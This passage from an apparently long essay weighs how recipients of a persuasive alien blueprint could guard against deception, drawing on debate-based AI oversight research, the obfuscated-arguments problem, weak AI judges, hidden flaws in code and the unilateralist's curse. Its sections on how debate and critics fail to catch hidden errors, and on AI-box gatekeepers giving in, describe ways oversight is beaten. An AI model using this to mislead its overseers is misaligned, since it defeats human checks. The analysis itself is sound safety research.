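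Some designs behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving cars on ordinary roads. An alien device could behave differently in tests without such software or any knowledge of human laboratories, because nearly every trial is smaller and shorter than real use.

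The committee should therefore choose its own tests and make some of them as close to real use as possible. Choosing its own tests would also protect it from a sender that recommends a test many harmful plants would pass. But even a small trial has to be reasonably safe. Releasing one self-copying nanobot may be as bad as releasing a billion, and testing Turchin's plutonium recipe would itself cause the disaster.

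A slower approach is to treat the rationale as a list of guesses about physics. Physicists could test each guess with equipment they designed themselves, and build a plant only once they understood the subject well enough to have designed it without help. The ideas would still come from the sender, but the physicists would no longer need its assurances. This could take a century, and a committee moved by the people who die each winter because they lack heating might be unwilling to wait.

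### Hidden flaws in readable work

Engineers could also inspect the drawings, but they might miss flaws like those in the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005. Entrants wrote short programs in the language C that looked clear and innocent but secretly did something harmful. Ideally, anyone who found the flaw would take it for an honest mistake.

John Meacham won a 2008 contest to write a program that blacks out part of an image. His program worked on files that store each pixel's brightness as a number written out in digits, from 0 for black to 255 for white. It replaced every digit in the chosen area with a zero, so 255 became 000, while 0 stayed 0. Both look black on a screen, but anyone who opens the file can count the zeros in each number and recover the hidden text.

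The 2015 contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was closer to the committee's problem. Entrants wrote software for inspectors to compare a warhead's radiation with a reference measurement. The software had to look correct but let a country pass off a fake warhead as real. In Linus Åkesson's winning entry, two files used the same name for number formats of different sizes, which made the program misread the measurements.

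The contest rewarded the best tricks and didn't measure how often reviewers miss such flaws. Still, human programmers managed to hide harmful behaviour in code that was short enough for an expert to read in full and written in a language with published rules. A far more capable sender would have many more places to hide something in a ten-gigabyte blueprint based on unfamiliar physics.

### Giving the sender an opponent

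In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to judge questions that are too hard for them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each pointing out the other's mistakes, and a person decides which has won. They hope that telling a lie is harder than exposing one. In a small experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59% with random pixels and 89% when two competing systems chose them.

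Debate could save the committee a lot of work. Suppose the sender claims that the plant can't overheat because each of 1,000 possible reactions in the core loses energy. The claim about each reaction depends on 1,000 calculations, and one of the million is wrong. A hundred physicists who each check one calculation every working day will get through about 25,000 in a year, which gives them a 2.5% chance of reaching the faulty one.

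An opponent that knows where the mistake is can point the committee to it. For example, it might say that reaction 412 gains energy. The system defending the plant then lists the thousand calculations for that reaction, and the opponent picks out the eighty-seventh. The committee has to check only that calculation.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail, in what is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because a simpler calculation contradicts it, without knowing where the mistake is. If it has to guess, it has one chance in a thousand of choosing the reaction that contains the mistake, and then one in a thousand of choosing the faulty calculation. In all but one debate in a million, it attacks a correct calculation, and the committee wrongly concludes that the plant is safe.

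Such an argument can be easy to construct. Someone could multiply two secret prime numbers, each thousands of digits long, and claim that the result is prime. To support the claim, they could split all the smaller numbers above 1 into a thousand ranges and state, for each range, that no number in it divides the result. A quick standard test shows that the result isn't prime, so at least one of the thousand statements must be false. The person who chose the primes knows where the mistake is, but anyone else would have to factor the number to trace the mistake to an actual divisor, which is far beyond existing computers.

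*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, proposes a debate between two systems. One, the prover, breaks its argument into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is correct, but doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover then has to choose a part whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that part.

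Suppose the estimator gives each of the 1,000 reactions a 99.9% chance of losing energy. If these chances are independent, the probability that all of them do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, far too low to justify building the plant. To save its argument, the prover has to name a reaction for which 99.9% is wrong. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it can't do this reliably.

This also causes problems for honest provers, because small doubts about many steps add up even when every step is correct. If the estimator gave 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the total would be 90%, so a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each step could decide the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee only for arguments that can survive small errors of this kind. The guarantee also requires the honest side to have about as much computing power as its opponent,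 and a superior sender would probably have far more than anyone on Earth. The prover in the example also didn't know where the mistake was, but a sender that had planted one would.

### Does debate help weaker judges?

An alien message contains only the sender's side of the argument, so the committee would have to build the opponent. The committee would also need an AI system to defend the design, since a distant sender can't reply.

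Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In these experiments, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. With human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

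Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of an AI model, and then chose again. Debate clearly helped, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but people still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

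The results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. A committee that asked an AI system to judge a debate for it could therefore end up worse off than with no debate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge strong models' answers to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right answers as they did without a critic. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, judges did much less checking of their own when they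 had a critic. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Their most useful result for a committee that has received a letter is that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, so it may not matter much that the sender can't reply.

But in those experiments the judge could see the whole problem, and the critic could show that a program was wrong by giving an input on which it failed. A critic trained on human science couldn't do the same for physics that nobody on Earth has discovered. Elasky and colleagues also cite a comparison of several oversight methods, including debate. In that comparison, every method succeeded less often as the overseen AI system became stronger.

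A critic would be most useful for finding omissions that people can investigate themselves. It might notice, for example, that every test in the rationale used an oxygen-free atmosphere. Engineers could then test a small prototype in ordinary air, inside a sealed chamber, without needing to understand the sender's physics.

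## What changes when many people read the same explanation?

A good critic might stop one committee from building a harmful plant, but anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up a radio message, so other committees may be reading the same explanation. Suppose 300 groups are able to build the plant, and the explanation has a 1% chance of convincing each of them. If the groups decide independently, the chance that none of them builds it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which leaves about a 95% chance that at least one does. To reduce that 95% to 5%, the explanation's chance of convincing each group would have to be less than 1 in 5,800.

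Turchin reasons similarly about programs. He expects most people to see the danger, but he thinks that if tens of thousands could get the message, somebody would run the program out of curiosity, even without any bait. Far fewer people could build a power plant, which takes money, engineers and several years. The danger depends on how many groups could act on the message, so a hostile sender would do better to send a design that a few people could build in a garage.

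### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the rabbits to illustrate a general problem. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgment of whether it would be good for everyone, someone will take it more often than they should, because the most optimistic person can act however many others disagree.

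In their model, no agent is selfish. Each agent estimates an action's true value with a random error that averages zero, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent wrongly acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

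The model assumes the errors are independent. Groups that read the same twenty pages would probably make some of the same mistakes, so it is less likely that one group would be convinced when the others aren't. In the extreme case, where the rationale convinces either every group or none, the figure falls from 95% back to 1%. Real groups differ in training, temperament and how badly they need the energy, so the true figure would be somewhere in between.

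In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often solve the problem before anyone has to reason about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it might have side effects, because later testing is meant to catch them. He expects the curse to matter most for small chances of enormous harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. An alien power plant could meet all three conditions, though people nearby would notice it being built.

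### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that the agents share their information and reasoning. This would help the 300 groups if they all knew about one another, but some might be working in secret. People can also still disagree after seeing the same facts.

A group can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. If the rationale convinces the group, it can reason that its decision matters only if nobody else builds the plant. In that case, the rationale probably failed to convince the others, which is evidence that the group has missed something. Bidders make the same correction for the winner's curse. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four.

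*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, points out that if every group holds back for this reason, the others' inaction no longer shows what they think of the rationale, and a convinced group can trust its own judgment again. One stable solution is for each convinced group to act with a low probability. Suppose there are fifteen groups, each right 75% of the time, safe and harmful plants are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each convinced group should then build with a probability of about 15%. This lowers the chance that somebody builds a harmful plant from 99% to about 43%. A majority vote would lower it to less than 2%.

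The third remedy is for agents to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year. This is a good precedent, but those scientists could identify one another and meet. A vote among nations is harder to organise, because a nation may want to take part while intending to build regardless of the result.

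Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. This is less of a problem for the power plant, because people who wrongly refuse to build it can change their minds later.

### When each side fears the other will accept

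The curse affects people who all want what is best for everyone. Rivals have a further reason to build. Turchin imagines one country deciphering a message from the Andromeda galaxy while others rush to build radio telescopes for fear of missing a strategic advantage. If the message offers power to whoever cooperates, the other countries can't tell whether the first one will accept, even if it swears that it won't and begs them not to either.

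Suppose, as before, that a country gains 1 from a safe plant, loses 5 from a harmful one and is 50% sure that the plant is safe. Without rivals, it should refuse to build, because it would lose 2 on average by building. Now suppose that a rival has the same design, a harmful plant would hurt both countries equally whoever built it, and a country would also lose 5 if it were the only one without a safe plant. If the rival is certain to build, refusing doesn't prevent the disaster and may leave the country behind. With these numbers, building looks better once the country thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to build. The rival can reason the same way, so both may build a plant that either would have refused alone. The rationale could lead both governments to build without convincing either that the plant is safe, if each thinks it might have convinced the other.

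In 2020, Ken Wisian and John Traphagan of the University of Texas warned that states might fight to monopolise contact with aliens. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that a monopoly is unlikely and would probably be worth little. They argue that medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons, and that if one country were advanced enough to exploit an alien insight quickly, others would be close behind. They also mention ITER, an international fusion project whose members, including the United States and China, have agreed to share their results.

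These are good reasons for a government not to race, but they may not convince one. Wright and colleagues accept that a false belief in a decisive advantage could start a conflict, and that it might be enough for one powerful leader to hold that belief. A persuasive rationale could easily produce it.

Garrett thinks the debate focuses too much on states. Some large companies have the computing power, AI systems and ground stations to record and decode a signal themselves, and they have no obligation to tell anyone what they find. He also argues that controlling a conversation with aliens is different from exploiting what a message contains. Many parties can receive the same message, so they would compete to be the first to decode and use it, which would reward speed over care. A company working in secret would have no outside critics, and other groups might not know it was reading the message.

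### More readers, more critics

More readers can also make everyone safer. If each of 300 groups has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw in the rationale, and they work independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one notices it. But this only helps if somebody notices the flaw before anyone builds the plant, and if the other groups recognise it as real among what may be hundreds of false alarms.

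The way the groups make decisions matters even more. Suppose each of the 300 groups misjudges 1% of harmful plants and 1% of safe ones, independently of the others:

| Rule | How often a harmful plant goes ahead | How often a safe plant goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may build | 95% | Almost always |
| A majority must agree | Almost never | Almost always |
| Every group must agree | Almost never | 5% |

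If every group must agree before a plant is built, each group has a veto, so a single mistaken group can block a safe plant. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. When a plant might cause a catastrophe, wrongly blocking it is usually better than wrongly allowing it.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) describes the same trade-off with two reviewers. If each approves 90% of safe designs and 10% of harmful ones, and either can approve a design alone, 99% of safe designs and 19% of harmful ones pass. If both must approve, 81% of safe designs and 1% of harmful ones pass. A safe design is 9 times as likely to pass as a harmful one with a single reviewer, about 5 times as likely when either of two can approve, and 81 times as likely when both must.

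Agreement among readers is much weaker evidence of safety when the sender can convince each reader to approve 89% of harmful designs. The likelihood ratio is only 1.02 if two independent readers both approve, and 1.14 if twelve do. A unanimous committee of 145 would raise the ratio to 5, the minimum for building if a harmful plant does five times as much harm as a safe one does good. But that committee would approve only about one safe plant in four million.

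A majority vote would do even worse against this sender, because a majority of readers would nearly always approve. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys results showing that, in suitable circumstances, large groups make better decisions than individuals. In the classic version, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. If each member is instead wrong more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. With 300 independent votes, a rationale that fools 45% of readers would win a majority about 4% of the time, but one that fools 55% would win about 95% of the time.

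Voting also protects people less when their errors are not independent. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, by Dietrich and List, argues that jurors and expert panels often rely on one shared body of evidence, contrary to what the classic theorem assumes. If that evidence is misleading, extra jurors can't correct it. Suppose one harmful plant in 200 has a rationale that fools everybody, and independent mistakes bring each group's error rate up to 1%. If any group may build, the chance that somebody builds a harmful plant is 78%, compared with 95% if all errors were independent. But a majority or unanimous vote approves 0.5% of harmful plants instead of almost none, and adding more groups would not reduce that.

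Readers can also create shared errors by copying one another. Suppose each member of a large committee judges correctly 90% of the time when deciding alone, but copies the chair half the time. When the chair is wrong, only about 45% of members vote correctly, so the committee is nearly always wrong too. Members could avoid this by writing down their verdicts before the discussion. They could also use different AI systems to translate the message, so that one system's mistake doesn't mislead everyone.

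### What the 2026 Declaration covers

SETI researchers already have rules that would give an alien message many readers. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026), researchers who confirm a detection should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Their report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content". They should also share all relevant data, methods and code with scientists worldwide, and store the data in at least two places. Nobody should reply before international consultations have taken place.

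These provisions have the same wording as in the draft of 25 September 2025, which *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reproduces in full. Elsewhere, the changes are minor. For example, the draft gave discoverers the "privilege but not the obligation" of making the first announcement, while the adopted text gives them the "opportunity". The adopted text also adds a request that researchers work with ethicists on standards for handling evidence.

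The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) said in its press release that the revision involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. That seems to overstate participation, because Garrett and colleagues report that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses.

Neither text covers whether recipients may build a design or run a program from a message. The Declaration calls for "precautionary protocols" only to protect the evidence of a detection. The Academy plans to add guidelines, and Garrett has proposed that they cover messages with usable content. The rules would still be voluntary, and he notes that states and companies are not parties to them.

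### Secrecy or openness?

Turchin wants the opposite policy. Only the finders and a small group of trustees would know exactly where the signal came from, and they would not publish the full text or keep it on a computer connected to the internet. If the message proved dangerous, a satellite would jam it. This could reduce the 300 groups to a handful. But Turchin admits that if the position and frequency leaked, people with private dishes one to three metres wide might be able to record a strong signal.

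Wright and colleagues don't think a signal could be kept secret for long. Radio telescopes are expensive because they can search the whole sky at many frequencies, but someone who knows where to listen needs only a simple receiver pointed at one place, which they estimate would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. Finders also have to give other observatories the details to confirm the signal. Wright says in *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?* (Cooper, 2022) that "you can't guard the coordinates and frequency with guns". Guards might also make other countries suspect a discovery and set off the race they were supposed to prevent.

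Wright is objecting here to Wisian and Traphagan, who suggested protecting radio telescopes the way nuclear power plants are protected. In *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, Wisian (2020) recommends binding treaties and international observatories with "uninterruptible data sharing", so he isn't proposing to keep messages secret. He fears that one country will keep a signal for itself by controlling the dozen or so facilities that he assumes could receive it. He and Wright disagree about the security measures and about how many telescopes could receive a signal, but both want many countries to have the data.

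Michael Michaud, a retired American diplomat who helped draft the original SETI protocol, doubts that sharing would happen automatically. He told Cooper that a military or intelligence agency might detect a signal first and hide it to avoid revealing what its equipment can do.

Garrett favours openness and thinks secrecy is riskier than disclosure. But he points out that nobody can withdraw a text once people have copied it widely, and that researchers may not yet understand a text when they have to decide whether to release it. People who find a text and withhold it can still publish it later, which is a good argument for a short delay.

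Keeping to a delay would be difficult because publishing, too, takes only one person. If ten people have the text and each independently has a 5% chance of deciding that the world should see it, there is a 40% chance that it gets out. The delay might also come too late. Garrett expects that researchers may recognise a signal's content only gradually, after they have announced where it comes from and other people have recorded it. The researchers could withhold the position until they had read the message, but then no other observatory could check that the signal was real.

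Openness seems better for the power plant. Few groups could build one, it would be hard to hide, and thousands of physicists could look for mistakes in the rationale. If someone could build the design in a garage, secrecy would be worth much more while it lasted, because once the design was public, critics would have to reach and convince every reader who might build it.

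## Should recipients refuse to read, or refuse to be moved?

Secrecy and openness affect who gets the text. A committee that already has it must still decide whether to read it, and what it may do afterwards. It could adopt any of these rules, or several together:

| Rule | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the message unread | Every kind of harm, if nobody else has a copy | Everything the message could teach, including true warnings |
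| Read it, but never follow its instructions | Building the design or running code | Any gift that people would have to build |
| Study the design without the rationale | Most of the sender's arguments | Safety limits and warnings that only the rationale contains |
| Let some people read and others decide | Direct persuasion of the deciders | Decisions by people who understand less |
| Wait for years before acting | Choices made in excitement or panic | Lives that an honest gift would have saved in the meantime |
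| Wait until a trusted AI can examine it | Some mistakes that people would miss | The same delay, and dependence on the AI |

### Destroying the message

Hippke and Learned say that people who want to take no risk should destroy a complex message, but destroying it might contain the threat only if the message arrives once and in one place. A transmitter that repeats its signal, like the one in Turchin's scenario, would soon supply another copy to anyone with a suitable receiver. Others could then read the message without any critics the most cautious group might have provided.

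Hippke and Learned still encourage reading messages. This is consistent with their warning, because they think joining a galactic network could bring considerable benefits, and a small risk can be worth taking for a large benefit. Cooper adds that deleting messages seems to defeat the purpose of searching for them.

Whether reading is worth the risk depends on what people do afterwards. Suppose the sender can make 89% of harmful designs convincing, and a committee initially thinks the plant is 50% likely to be safe. A safe plant brings a gain of 1 and a harmful one a loss of 1,000. If the committee builds whenever the rationale convinces it, it will lose about 445 on average. If it instead resolves never to build and reads only to learn the physics, which is worth 1, it will gain on average only if its chance of breaking that resolution is below about 1 in 445.

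The closest evidence on how well people keep such a resolution comes from the AI-box games, where half of the recorded cases ended with the gatekeeper giving in. A committee with a letter should do much better, but it would have to do more than two hundred times better.

### Reading without following instructions

Turchin would let scientists decipher a message, but he wants to add two lines to SETI's rules saying that no one should follow any instructions in it, and that no one should run a program or build a mechanism it describes.

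The committee can apply this rule without judging the rationale or deciding whether the plant is safe, and anyone can see when construction starts. The rule is harder to apply to knowledge. If physicists spend fifty years testing the sender's theory and then design their own plant, they haven't followed any instructions, but the sender may have wanted exactly this. A rule strict enough to forbid it would forbid almost any use of the message, while a loose rule would let engineers make minor changes to the sender's design and call it their own. A reasonable test is whether the builders can defend every safety claim without citing the message.

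The rule also applies to warnings. Turchin imagines a message that warns people not to experiment with a certain particle because the experiment could destroy their planet. The warning might be true, or it might be a trick to deprive humanity of a technology. Heeding it would mean following an instruction, so his rule would forbid it. That seems wrong, because people can easily pause an experiment and resume it later. The rule makes more sense if it covers only actions that people can't undo.

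### Hiding the rationale

The committee could give its engineers the drawings and lock away the twenty pages of explanation. Some experiments on false explanations support this, since adding reasons made false headlines more believable. But most of the effect came from the verdict alone, and the drawings already imply that the device is worth building. Engineers might also make up their own reasons for going ahead, as the delegates do in *Contact*.

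Hiding the rationale may also hide a danger. Suppose an honest sender explains on page twelve that the coolant explodes on contact with water. Engineers who had only the drawings might put the plant beside a river. Even a dishonest rationale contains testable claims, and a failed test would expose the sender. A small group could instead reduce the twenty pages to a plain list of predictions and operating limits, without the appeals to pity. This would remove much of the rhetoric, but it wouldn't filter out false premises.

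Some philosophical work supports separating readers from deciders. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that amateurs can sometimes resist misleading arguments better than experts. An amateur who can't find a flaw may reasonably think the argument would look good to anyone who doesn't understand the subject, but an expert can't explain the failure that way. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur helps. In his view, an amateur should recognize that an expert who found no flaw would become less confident in the belief under challenge, and should do the same.

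Fantl accepts that amateurs may lose their advantage if they learn that experts have looked for a flaw and found none. The deciders would learn this from the readers' report. The rationale would then persuade them indirectly, made more credible by the readers' reputations.

The readers could avoid this by reporting only specific flaws and test results, never whether the text had convinced them. An empty list would still reveal that they had found no flaws, so the deciders would have to agree in advance to give it almost no weight. They would lose very little information by doing so if the sender can make 89% of harmful designs convincing.

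### Waiting

Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of AI's effect on political opinions disappeared within a year, which favours a long delay. A short delay may achieve nothing. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which about fifty people talked with a chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgments. Compared with a neutral chatbot, it shifted their judgments by 0.11 on an index of proportional change immediately afterwards, and by 0.13 two weeks later.

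The committee will also have the message on file, and rereading it could make it more persuasive. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies of people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. After a correction for small-study effects, which can arise when researchers leave weak results unpublished, repetition raised ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. More than a week after the first reading, the effect was still 0.25, and earlier studies had found it even in people who knew the relevant facts. A committee that reread the twenty pages every winter might therefore trust them more each time without learning anything. The effect is small, though, and most of the studies used short statements such as trivia, not arguments that people examine for months.

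Resolving to be careful may not help. In the same analysis, warning people that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Asking them to judge each statement when they first read it reduced the effect of repetition to 0.10, although some studies suggest this protection lasts only about two days. Indicating that particular statements were false worked better, and on average made repeated statements seem less true than new ones.

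The committee doesn't know which of the sender's statements are false, but it could write down its doubts on first reading and print them beside the text in every later copy. This would also guard against the sleeper effect described in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*. People remember a message but gradually stop connecting it with their reason for distrusting it, so it becomes more persuasive.

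A delay is more useful if people can learn something during it. Turchin thinks the best protection would be to postpone SETI until humanity has its own superintelligent AI, which could work like antivirus software. Panov told him that postponement would fail and that a controlled international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin also admits that our AI might fall victim to an alien AI that had evolved for millions of years longer.

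That last danger is smaller if nobody runs the alien program, because our AI would then read only a fixed text. But the AI could still accept a false premise about undiscovered physics, just as people could. People would also need grounds for trusting the AI. If they couldn't follow its analysis, they would still have to decide whether to believe a rationale, but it would come from their own AI rather than the sender.

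They might also lose some of their own ability to check. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people spotted misinformation more accurately while an AI was helping them. Over four weeks, their accuracy on new items they judged alone after the help fell about twice as fast as their accuracy on items they judged before it. The paper suggests that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain part of the decline.

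### Epistemic learned helplessness

Recipients could instead read everything and refuse to be persuaded. In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world, which seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which won him over to Velikovsky again.

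Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Several were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors. If someone now shows him a brilliant argument against the professors' view, he will say that it makes complete sense and not change his mind.

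He points out that Bayes' rule supports him wherever false arguments sound as convincing as true ones.

His experience with the cranks also suggests a test. A committee could ask AI systems to invent ten incompatible theories of an unfamiliar reactor and write a persuasive essay for each. If eight of the essays convinced the members, they would know that at least seven of those eight were wrong, even without knowing which, and would have good reason to distrust their reaction to the sender's essay.

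Alexander uses this policy only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. The sender's rationale fits that description, but it relies on undiscovered physics, so the committee has no experts to believe instead and can only fall back on not building.

A law student who commented on the repost described a case in which nearly everyone might have done better to distrust good arguments. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory sterilisation. The student found that virtually everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons, so, as the student says, he may just have been lucky. Still, the case is a reason to let committee members vote against a design without first refuting its rationale.

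Learned helplessness also leads people to reject true arguments, some of them urgent. When Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, which were then common in spray cans, most people couldn't judge the chemistry. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. A government that ignored every strange argument it couldn't evaluate would have kept allowing them. Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks people without his habit are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but also that only they can notice when something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

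Readers who refuse to treat an argument as evidence can still use it to decide what to measure, which avoids some of the harm of refusing. Chemists could test the reactions that Molina and Rowland described. If an alien message warned of an approaching comet, astronomers could look for it without trusting the sender. Refusal does the most harm when an argument is true, urgent and impossible to check in time.

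### When is it reasonable to ignore an argument?

Philosophers have studied a similar question since Saul Kripke described the dogmatism paradox. If something is true, any evidence against it is misleading. So people who know it is true seem entitled to decide in advance to ignore all evidence against it.

Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, argues that this is unreasonable because it makes beliefs depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose two equally reliable experts disagree about the power plant. A dogmatist who visits one expert first will believe her and then dismiss the other as misleading. If the other expert's office had been closer, the dogmatist would have gone there first and ended up with the opposite belief.

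A committee can avoid this fault by discounting the sender's arguments because of the sender's skill, whatever the arguments conclude. It then ends up with the same belief whichever page it reads first. It would be just as unmoved by a brilliant essay from the same sender against a human design.

Kelly allows some exceptions. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and his contemporaries were right to reject his arguments even though they almost certainly couldn't say where the mistake was. Fantl extends this to controversial questions such as who shot President Kennedy. He argues that if you know an argument is misleading, you should disregard it, even if every step seems compelling and you can't find a flaw. He acknowledges that this principle doesn't help people work out when they know something.

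Neither exception lets the committee dismiss the rationale as false, because the committee doesn't know that the plant is harmful. It can only leave its belief at 50%, which is enough reason to refuse to build the plant, given what the committee could lose.

The committee could still study the rationale in what Fantl calls a closed-minded way, unwilling to change its confidence even if it finds no flaw. Fantl is wary of doing this in conversation, because people tend either to pretend to be open to persuasion or to seem condescending. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, thinks such engagement can be fruitful. Fantl's objection has little force when the committee is only reading a letter, since nobody is there to deceive or offend.

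Members who are sure the plant is a trap could be especially useful. Kelly cites evidence that people are better at finding fallacies in arguments whose conclusions they disbelieve. These members' suspicion may lead them to a flaw in the rationale that everyone can then see, though the suspicion isn't a reason to reject the rationale.

These arguments concern people who have already read the message. Salow (2024) argues in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that knowing something doesn't justify taking precautions beforehand, such as avoiding people who disagree. But he assumes that people will respond rationally to whatever they learn. When they won't, he says, avoiding evidence needn't be dogmatic.

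This helps us assess a story that Kelly quotes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A friend begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend gave two reasons: Peirce was no economist and might be taken in by fallacies, and he already accepted free trade as the truth. The second reason is dogmatic, but the first could be good if Peirce really was that easy to mislead. Likewise, a committee that failed the test with the ten invented theories would have a respectable reason not to read the twenty pages.

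### Turchin's case for accepting

Turchin, who proposed the rule against following instructions, also describes a situation in which people should break it. Suppose 99% of young civilizations die out, so humanity has a 1% chance of survival. A message offers an AI with a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of killing everyone. Running it would make survival 50 times as likely.

The reasoning is valid. If survival is all that matters and there are only two options, people should accept whenever the AI gives them a better chance than they would have without it. But if humanity's real chance without the AI is 80%, accepting the same offer cuts that chance to 50%.

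The 1% might also have come from the message. Suppose the committee's own estimate is 80%, and the sender writes that it has watched thousands of young civilizations and that 99% of them died. If the committee assigns this claim a probability *w*, its overall estimate of survival without the AI is 80% − 79% × *w*. Accepting looks better only when *w* is above 38%. A hostile sender would have good reason to make the claim whether or not it was true, so the claim alone shouldn't bring a sceptical committee close to 38%.

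Turchin has better evidence in mind. He describes people who doubt they can build a safe AI of their own and who can see signs of an approaching catastrophe. They could judge their own ability and those signs without believing anything in the message.

He also argues from the existence of a message, not its contents. Hostile messages can spread only if most young civilizations die out, so finding one would be evidence that they usually do. But this inference assumes the message is hostile, and in that case the AI is unlikely to offer a 50% chance of rescue. A friendly message might support a similar conclusion, since the altruists he imagines write because they know most young civilizations destroy themselves. It would be weaker evidence, because friendly senders could have many other reasons to write.

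The 50% is just as uncertain. Turchin assumes it in this example, although his selection argument also gives even odds that a signal is hostile. If each infected civilization sent only a thousand times as many signals as a healthy one, the hostile share would fall to about one in ten thousand, and accepting might look wise even with an 80% chance of survival. But healthy civilizations may rarely send programs and ask strangers to run them. If only one in ten thousand of their signals contained such a request, and every hostile signal did, a message of that kind would again have even odds of being hostile. Nobody on Earth can measure either number, and recipients can't rely on the sender's own account of how honest most senders are.

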